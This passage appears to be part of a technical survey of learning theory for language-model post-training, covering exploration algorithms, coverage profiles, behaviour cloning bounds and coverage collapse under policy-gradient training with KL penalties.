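Foster and colleagues call an algorithm proper if every response it labels is a fresh draw from some policy $\pi_\theta$ in its class. XPO is proper, as is any other method that explores by sampling from the policy in the class that minimizes any given training loss. They prove that no proper algorithm can both use a polynomial number of labels and run in polynomial time, even if the running time may grow polynomially with $e^{1/\beta}$. SpannerSampling does both under the same conditions. The impossibility proof assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, a widely used but unproved conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for randomized algorithms.

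The proof turns a logic puzzle, finding the true-or-false assignment that satisfies the most clauses of a formula, into an alignment problem. Each response corresponds to a clause, and $\theta^*$ encodes the best assignment. Every policy in the class gives nearly all its probability to a blank, uninformative response unless its own $\theta$ satisfies many clauses, and finding such a $\theta$ is about as hard as the puzzle itself. A proper algorithm that samples without finding one will use its labels on blank responses. SpannerSampling can draw blanks too, but it discards them unlabelled. The theorem restricts only how an algorithm explores, not the form of its final policy.

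### Exploring one step at a time

The coverage coefficient concerns whole responses, so small differences per token multiply over a long response. If the optimal policy makes each of 100 tokens twice as likely as the base model does, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, although the largest ratio for any single token is 2. Foster and colleagues give a multi-turn version of SpannerSampling whose computation depends on the ratio for single tokens. It works backwards from the last token, fits a policy for each position, and keeps a set of informative partial responses it can return to. It can also treat a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof, as a single step.

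The gain requires the further assumption that the optimal policy is a linear softmax at every token. A reward that is linear in the features doesn't guarantee this. Foster and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, and its dependence on the other quantities is much worse than SpannerSampling's.

All these algorithms also rely on fixed features. A transformer's features change during training, and Foster and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend the method to such realistic models. They call support for nonlinear policies perhaps the most important open question. They expect the general principle to carry over, which is to use computation to find representative responses before asking for feedback.

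### Exploration with a real model's hidden states

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) tried this principle on real models in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*. They average the language model's last-layer hidden states over the tokens of a response and compress the result to 512 numbers, which serve as the features. The novelty score has the same form as SpannerSampling's.

In their test-time experiments, the model generates a large pool of responses to a question. Their method, RepExp, repeatedly picks the response most novel relative to those already picked, and a verifier checks the selection for a correct answer. This reduces calls to the verifier but doesn't save computation. The tests covered Qwen, Llama, Phi and Mistral models on mathematics, coding and number puzzles. With Qwen-2.5-14B, RepExp improved verifier efficiency over random selection by more than 50%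 on four of the five tasks. The benefit was largest on hard questions. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their hidden states describe the responses poorly. So the method depends on the base model both to generate the responses and to represent their differences usefully.

RepExp had its largest effect in a preliminary test with proteins, where it needed 6.7 checks on average to find a plausible sequence, compared with 240.3 for random selection. The checks were computer predictions of structure, used in place of laboratory work.

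For post-training, Tuyls and colleagues added the novelty score to the reward in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. Ordinary GRPO raised pass@k for small $k$ but lowered it for large $k$, which suggests that it concentrated on solutions the base model was already likely to produce. RepExp largely avoided this loss. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, it did as well with 80 attempts as GRPO with 256. Compared with a method that gives extra reward to unlikely correct answers, RepExp did slightly worse on AIME up to 64 attempts and better beyond that.

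Tuyls and colleagues also found that RepExp's responses were less likely under the base model than GRPO's, and concluded that deliberate exploration may lead to new behaviour. The pass@k results are better evidence, since a bonus for novelty will produce unusual responses whether or not they are useful, but AIME 2024 has only 30 questions. The post-training version verifies every response it samples, so it leaves out the step that saves labels in SpannerSampling. Tuyls and colleagues say that selecting responses inside the training loop is possible, but that they chose the bonus because it is more practical.

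Separate evidence suggests that online methods can reduce the amount of human feedback needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), an online RLHF algorithm matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 human choices while using fewer than 20,000. The algorithm combined uncertainty-guided exploration with a modified training signal and continual updates, so the tenfold reduction can't be attributed to deliberate exploration alone.

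### How rare is too rare?

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the base model directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation, with no credit for near misses. They also primed a version of each model by training it on examples of the quotation before reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of responses containing the quotation.

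| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Primed, before | Primed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | 28.75 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 14.04 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.96 | 92.5 |

The unmodified model that started at about 3.5% learned the quotation, and the one that started at about 0.5% did not. Clay and colleagues write that the second model "failed entirely", although it reached 10%. The two models also differ in size, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the small models succeeded once primed and the largest model learned nothing when it started at zero.

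These numbers don't establish a general threshold between 0.5% and 3.5%. A model that succeeds 0.48% of the time gives the right response about once in 208 tries, which the theory would count as good coverage. A longer run or more samples per step might therefore have been enough. In another test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.9% on a single AIME problem, slightly higher than the successful model in the table, but reached only 10.2%.

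When Clay and colleagues instead gave partial credit for closeness to the quotation, the model that had started at 0.48% reached nearly 50%. On the AIME problem, they used another language model to award credit for five intermediate steps, and accuracy rose to 92.2%. But they had built this reward around a known solution to that one problem, so it supplied much of the guidance that the base model lacked.

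### Checking partial answers, or returning to them

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves how much partial credit can help in principle. In its setting, each prompt has one correct response of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $k$, and the policy is again linear in fixed features. An outcome reward is 1 for the complete correct response and 0 for anything else. A process reward shows after each token whether the response is correct so far.

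With outcome rewards, a form of policy gradient (the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO) does well on prompts where the base model already gives the correct response with a reasonable probability $\alpha$, and the number of reward checks it needs grows as $1/\alpha$. Where the base model is no better than random guessing, $1/\alpha$ is $k^N$, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that every algorithm needs this many checks in the worst case. Better pre-training doesn't remove the barrier. In their worst case, either the base model has seen too few examples to beat chance on the hard prompts, or it has seen enough that ordinary supervised training already reaches the target accuracy.

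With process rewards, the learner can settle one token before trying the next. For $N$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $k$, this takes about $Nk$ checks in the worst case instead of $k^N$, ignoring shared factors. For 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 5 million checks instead of about $10^{470}$.

Here poor coverage increases the amount of feedback needed as well as the computation, which seems to conflict with the result of Foster and colleagues. But they assume that the reward is linear in the features, so each label gives information about many other responses. When the reward is 1 for a single response and 0 for the rest, a failed attempt rules out little besides itself. Whether deliberate exploration can save labels therefore depends on how much one label reveals about untried responses.

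*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) keeps the outcome reward and changes how the learner may use the base model. Suppose the correct response is a long chain of tokens, and at each point on the chain the base model slightly prefers the correct next token. After a wrong token, its predictions carry no information. A learner that must start every response from the beginning will almost never get far along the chain. Seeing the model's full next-token probabilities doesn't help, because the learner sees them only along the paths it samples. If the learner can return to a partial response and sample the next token repeatedly, it can find the chain one step at a time.

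For a chain of 100 tokens, with two options for each token and a 60% preference for the right one, Rege's lower bound is about $3 \times 10^{21}$ queries for a learner that always starts from the beginning. A learner that can return to partial responses needs about 38,000 queries to recover the whole chain with 95% confidence. Rege extends this exponential gap to KL-regularized post-training, with the same reward, objective and policy class for both learners. Foster and colleagues' multi-turn algorithm also benefits from being able to return to partial responses.

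Both approaches replace the probability of a whole response with something closer to the probability of the next token. Process rewards work even with a base model that picks tokens at random, provided that it is possible to build a checker that recognizes every correct partial answer. Returning to partial responses does not require a better checker, but the base model must already favor the right token at each step. An imperfect checker may not be enough. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that algorithms that can sample from any partial response and score it with an approximate reward model can still need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the response.

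## Late 2025 and 2026: What next-token prediction gives the base model

All the results so far take the base model as given. If post-training depends on how often that model already produces good responses, then it matters how pre-training affects that frequency. Foster and his co-authors studied this question using the theory of imitation.

### Pre-training as imitation

In imitation learning, a system learns from an expert's demonstrations, without a reward signal. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict what the expert did in each situation. Next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning in which the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the text. Supervised fine-tuning does the same with demonstrations chosen by the developer.

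The usual worry about behaviour cloning is that errors compound. A driving model trained to imitate an expert drifts slightly, encounters a view of the road that the expert's data never contained, and makes a worse mistake. A language model similarly has to continue from its own earlier mistakes. The classical analysis therefore multiplies the per-step error rate by the sequence length, $H$.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models, can avoid this. The loss for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Summed over a response, this is minus the log-probability of the whole response, so training fits whole sequences even though it proceeds token by token. If the expert is deterministic, a policy $\hat\pi$ trained on $n$ demonstrations satisfies

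$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert and $R$ is the largest total reward. The length $H$ doesn't appear. With $R = 1$, 100,000 demonstrations and a logarithm of 100, the shortfall is at most 0.008 for responses of any length. The classical bound, ignoring constants, is already 1 at 1,000 tokens and so guarantees nothing.

The proof uses the chance that the model and the expert disagree anywhere in a response. Until they first disagree, the preceding text is the same for both, so this chance is the same whichever of them is writing. The proof therefore doesn't require analyzing how the model behaves on text unlike the expert's.

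The result requires that the policy class contain the expert, and that neither the total reward nor the complexity of the class grow with length. The complexity condition is plausible for a transformer, which uses the same weights at every position. For a nondeterministic expert, such as a human writer, the error shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but still doesn't depend on $H$. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster, Block and Misra found that longer tasks didn't increase the error. They found mostly the same in simplified tests of language generation, though they call those results more nuanced.

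### When no available model fits the data

No language model of limited size can exactly represent all the text on the internet. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when the class contains only an approximation to the data distribution. They look for guarantees of the form

$$D^2(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \le C_{\text{apx}} \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D^2(\pi, \pi^*) + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}}^2,$$

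where $D$ is the Hellinger distance between distributions over whole responses and $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ vanishes as the data grow. The factor $C_{\text{apx}}$ measures how much worse the trained model is than the best one in the class.

With the logarithmic loss, $C_{\text{apx}}$ can grow in proportion to the sequence length $H$, even when every model in the class is well behaved. If the best model in the class has a squared distance of 0.0001, then, ignoring constants, training may return one with a squared distance of 0.01 for 100 tokens and 0.1 for 1,000, even with more data.

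The data contain enough information to do better. The ρ-estimator, which compares models on the probabilities of whole responses, keeps $C_{\text{apx}}$ constant, but it requires an impractical search over pairs of models. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that minimizes a sum of separate losses for each token can reduce $C_{\text{apx}}$ below order $H$, a limit they call the next-token prediction barrier. The theorem concerns classes with separate parameters for each position, which transformers don't have, and in its worst case the best model's squared distance from the data is only $2^{-H}$. For linear softmax models, they also show under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can keep $C_{\text{apx}}$ constant.

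Both papers study how closely the model imitates the data, which determines how good a single response will be. Post-training can work even if the imitation is much less close. A model that is usually wrong may still be a good starting point if it gives the right answer once in 50 tries.

### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, a paper with Foster as last author that later appeared at ICLR 2026, define a measure suited to this weaker requirement. For a data distribution $\pi$ and a trained model $\hat\pi$, the coverage profile is

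$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \mathbb{P}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

The coverage profile is the probability that a response drawn from the data is at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under the data distribution, so lower values are better. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the data distribution to its probability under the model, so a single response with far too little probability under the model can make it very large. The coverage profile counts that response only in proportion to how often it occurs in the data.

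$N$ corresponds to the number of responses drawn from the model. If a correct response is at most $N$ times less likely under the model than under a policy that always answers correctly, about $N$ draws should be enough to find one. Chen and colleagues prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards and a perfect checker, best-of-N's shortfall is of the same order as $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, measured against a policy that does the task well. The training data needn't be as good as that policy. For example, if 10% of the data's responses to a task are correct and $\mathrm{Cov}_{100} = 0.01$ relative to the data, then about 1,000 draws will fail to produce a correct response roughly 10% of the time. But if the data contain almost no correct responses, imitating them well won't help.

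The measure can also be too strict. On a mathematics problem where only the final answer matters, a model may reach the correct answer by reasoning that differs from anything in the data. Under $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, this is a failure to cover the data's response, even though best-of-N would succeed.

Cross-entropy, the usual measure of pre-training, is the average logarithmic loss on the data. It differs only by a constant that depends on the data from the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)$, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\hat\pi)$ over the data's responses. $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the fraction of those responses for which $\log(\pi/\hat\pi)$ is at least $\log N$, so two models with the same KL divergence can have very different values of $\mathrm{Cov}_N$.

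Suppose model A matches the data exactly on 99% of prompts, but on the other 1% gives every response $e^{500}$ times too little probability, which for a 500-token response is an average factor of $e$ per token. Model B gives every response to every prompt 150 times too little probability. Both are about 5 nats from the data (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The last two rows of the table assume that every response in the data is correct and that model B puts its remaining probability on incorrect ones.

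| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the data | 5.00 | 5.01 |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ | 0.01 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_{200}$ | 0.01 | 0 |
| Success with 100 draws | 99% | 49% |
| Success with 1,000 draws | 99% | 99.9% |

Model A is much better for a developer who can draw 100 samples, and model B is slightly better for one who can draw 1,000. Cross-entropy can't distinguish these cases. It does guarantee that $\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \mathrm{KL}/(\log N - 1)$, but with a KL divergence of 5 nats, a developer would need $N = e^{501}$ to guarantee a coverage profile of at most 0.01. The KL divergence of a whole response also tends to grow with its length, which weakens the guarantee further.

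### Why next-token prediction improves coverage

If cross-entropy guarantees so little, it is puzzling that pre-training produces useful base models. Chen and colleagues start their explanation with rare responses. Suppose a response makes up 0.1% of the data and does not appear among 500 training examples, which has about a 61% chance of happening. The model that best fits those examples gives the response zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite. But $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is only 0.001, because the response the model misses makes up only 0.1% of the data.

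The general argument compares the trained model with the true distribution on the training examples. If a model gives 1% of the responses in the data a probability at least 100 times too low, then 10,000 examples will include about 100 of these responses. Each lowers the model's log-likelihood by at least $\log 100$ relative to the true distribution, for a total loss of at least about 460 nats. To be the best fit, the model would have to gain at least as much on the other examples. But a model can beat the true distribution on the training data only by overfitting, and the size of the model class limits how much it can gain that way. So training rules out models with poor coverage. The argument depends only on the number of badly covered examples, so it holds whether their probabilities are too low by a factor of 100 or $e^{500}$.

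The resulting theorem assumes that the class contains the data distribution and that training finds the exact best fit. For $N \ge 8$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\log N}\left(\frac{\log \mathcal{N}(\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\right) + \frac{\log \mathcal{N}(c \log N) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(\alpha)$ is the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class to within $\alpha$ in log-probability, and $c$ is a constant. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows. The second term counts models coarsely, treating two as the same even if their probabilities differ by a factor of $N^c$. The comparable guarantee for KL divergence has an extra factor that can be proportional to $H$. Coverage generalizes faster than cross-entropy in the sense that a given amount of data can guarantee good coverage while the KL divergence is still large.

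Length can still matter for linear softmax models with very many features, because the bound depends on how many tokens are hard to predict from the text before them. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, but if every token were uncertain, the number of examples needed would grow with $H$.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of length by training small GPT-2-style transformers to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length, while the coverage profile hardly changed. They designed the task to show this by making 6% of the graphs too hard for the model to learn from the available examples.

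### When the loss falls and coverage gets worse

In another of their experiments, cross-entropy and coverage moved in opposite directions. Each graph had four valid paths, and the training data followed one of them, chosen by one rule in 90% of graphs and by the opposite rule in the other 10%. The prompt contained enough information to tell which rule applied, but working it out was too hard for the model.

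They first trained a transformer on a balanced mixture that included both kinds of graph, then fine-tuned it on the 90/10 mixture for 50,000 steps. The KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning, but the coverage profile and pass@N for large $N$ improved at first and then got worse. The best checkpoint came partway through, when the model handled both kinds of graph about equally well.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model can't tell the graphs apart and follows the common rule with probability $q$. Cross-entropy is lowest at $q = 0.9$, where a single attempt succeeds 82% of the time, compared with 50% at $q = 0.5$. With ten attempts, the success rate is 96.5% at $q = 0.9$ and 99.9% at $q = 0.5$. At $q = 0.9$ the model rarely tries the less common rule, so it often fails on the graphs that need it.

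This result is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the model class contains the data distribution. Here the model couldn't in practice represent the difference between the two kinds of graph, so fitting one better meant fitting the other worse. Chen and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can still find good coverage with a poorly fitting class if the class is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its models, but classes of neural networks generally aren't convex. The experiment shows that the problem can occur in one small synthetic task built to produce it. How often it happens in large-scale pre-training is an open question, though Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments on mathematical reasoning in which pass@N also fell as training continued.

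### Selecting and training models for coverage

Their most practical proposal is a tournament for choosing among checkpoints. For each pair, the developer counts how often the rival gives a held-out response at least $N$ times the probability the candidate gives it. The winner is the candidate whose highest count against any rival is lowest. This needs only the models' probabilities on existing text, with no reward or downstream task. The guarantee covers any finite set of candidates, even if none fits the data well, but it is loose. With $N = 10{,}000$, for example, it can relate the winner's coverage at a budget of one million to the best candidate's coverage at a budget of 100. In the graph experiment, the tournament chose checkpoints with better pass@N than the one with the lowest KL divergence. A developer who has a checker for the target task could measure pass@N directly, so the tournament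 is most useful when the later tasks are unknown.

The other two proposals change training or generation. Chen and colleagues prove the benefits only for linear softmax models with fixed features and report no experiments on either proposal.

Stochastic gradient descent updates the model after each example or small batch. Some prompts produce gradients that grow with the response length $H$, so training is stable only with a small learning rate, which slows learning from the other prompts. In the worst case, coverage after $T$ steps is no better than about $H/(T \log N)$. Gradient normalization divides each batch's gradient by its norm plus a small constant. This removes the dependence on $H$, but the number of examples needed then grows faster with the accuracy required. Adam, the optimizer used in the graph experiments, does something similar for each parameter separately, and Chen and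 colleagues suggest, "somewhat speculatively", that this may improve its coverage too.

In test-time training, the model takes a small gradient step after each token it generates, making that token more likely, and returns to its original weights once the response is complete. Combined with token-by-token updates during training, this also removes the dependence on $H$. It requires an update for every token generated, and best-of-N would multiply the number of updates by $N$.

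### Does coverage survive post-training?

Good coverage in the base model is useful only if post-training doesn't destroy it. In their November 2026 paper on policy optimization, Huang and colleagues prove that post-training can destroy it. They use a different measure, response coverage, which is the average number of draws needed to get an optimal response. In their example, the base model needs at most six draws on average. They then train it with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method behind PPO and GRPO, using exact gradients so there is no sampling noise.

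The average reward rises throughout training, but the probability of an optimal response becomes exponentially small before it recovers. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, training passes through a policy that needs about $e^{c/\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$ draws to produce an optimal response, where $c$ is a constant. Training also takes at least that many steps. Best-of-N on the original base model would need only a handful of draws.

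Average reward can rise while coverage falls. Suppose a model gives the best response (reward 1) 20% of the time, a nearly as good one (reward 0.95) 70% of the time, and a worthless one (reward 0) otherwise. REINFORCE changes a response's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average reward, so the common response's score rises more than the best one's. After one step with a learning rate of 0.2, the average reward has risen from 0.865 to 0.867, but the best response's probability has fallen to 19.95%. The effect lasts much longer in the theorem's example.

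The usual KL penalty doesn't prevent coverage collapse. $\beta$ has to be small to allow a nearly optimal policy, and the penalty is then too weak to pull the policy back until coverage is already very poor. Huang and colleagues note that Online DPO has the same weakness because it also measures the penalty from the original base model. Coverage collapse might help explain why GRPO lowered pass@k for large $k$ in the experiments of Tuyls and colleagues, but those experiments didn't test for it.

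The remedy is to use a strong penalty and periodically reset the reference policy to the current one. If the developer could solve each round exactly, the policy after $t$ rounds would be

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{t\, r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is still the original base model. The best response never becomes less likely, and the shortfall in reward is at most $\beta \log C / t$, where $C$ is the base model's response coverage. With $C = 6$ and $\beta = 1$, that is under 0.02 after 100 rounds.

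Real training solves each round only approximately. If each policy over the same 100 rounds is within about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ nats of its target, the theorem guarantees that on at least 79% of prompts, every policy along the way gives an optimal response at least half as often as the base model did. Huang and colleagues prove, for linear softmax policies only, that simplified versions of PPO, GRPO and the method behind the Kimi models can meet such requirements with a reasonable number of samples and steps. Their main demonstration is a toy problem with exact gradients. Some developers, including DeepSeek, already reset the reference, but taking only one to four gradient steps per round is common, and the theory supports solving each round more fully.

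Resets protect a narrower kind of coverage than pre-training provides. A policy that always gives the same optimal response has perfect response coverage, even if it has lost every other solution in the data. Resets also gradually weaken the KL penalty. The policy $\pi_t$ optimizes the original objective with $\beta$ divided by $t$, so after 100 rounds the penalty is effectively 100 times weaker. This is harmless in this theory, where the rewards are correct, but it would bring back the risk of overoptimization with a reward model fitted to limited preference data.
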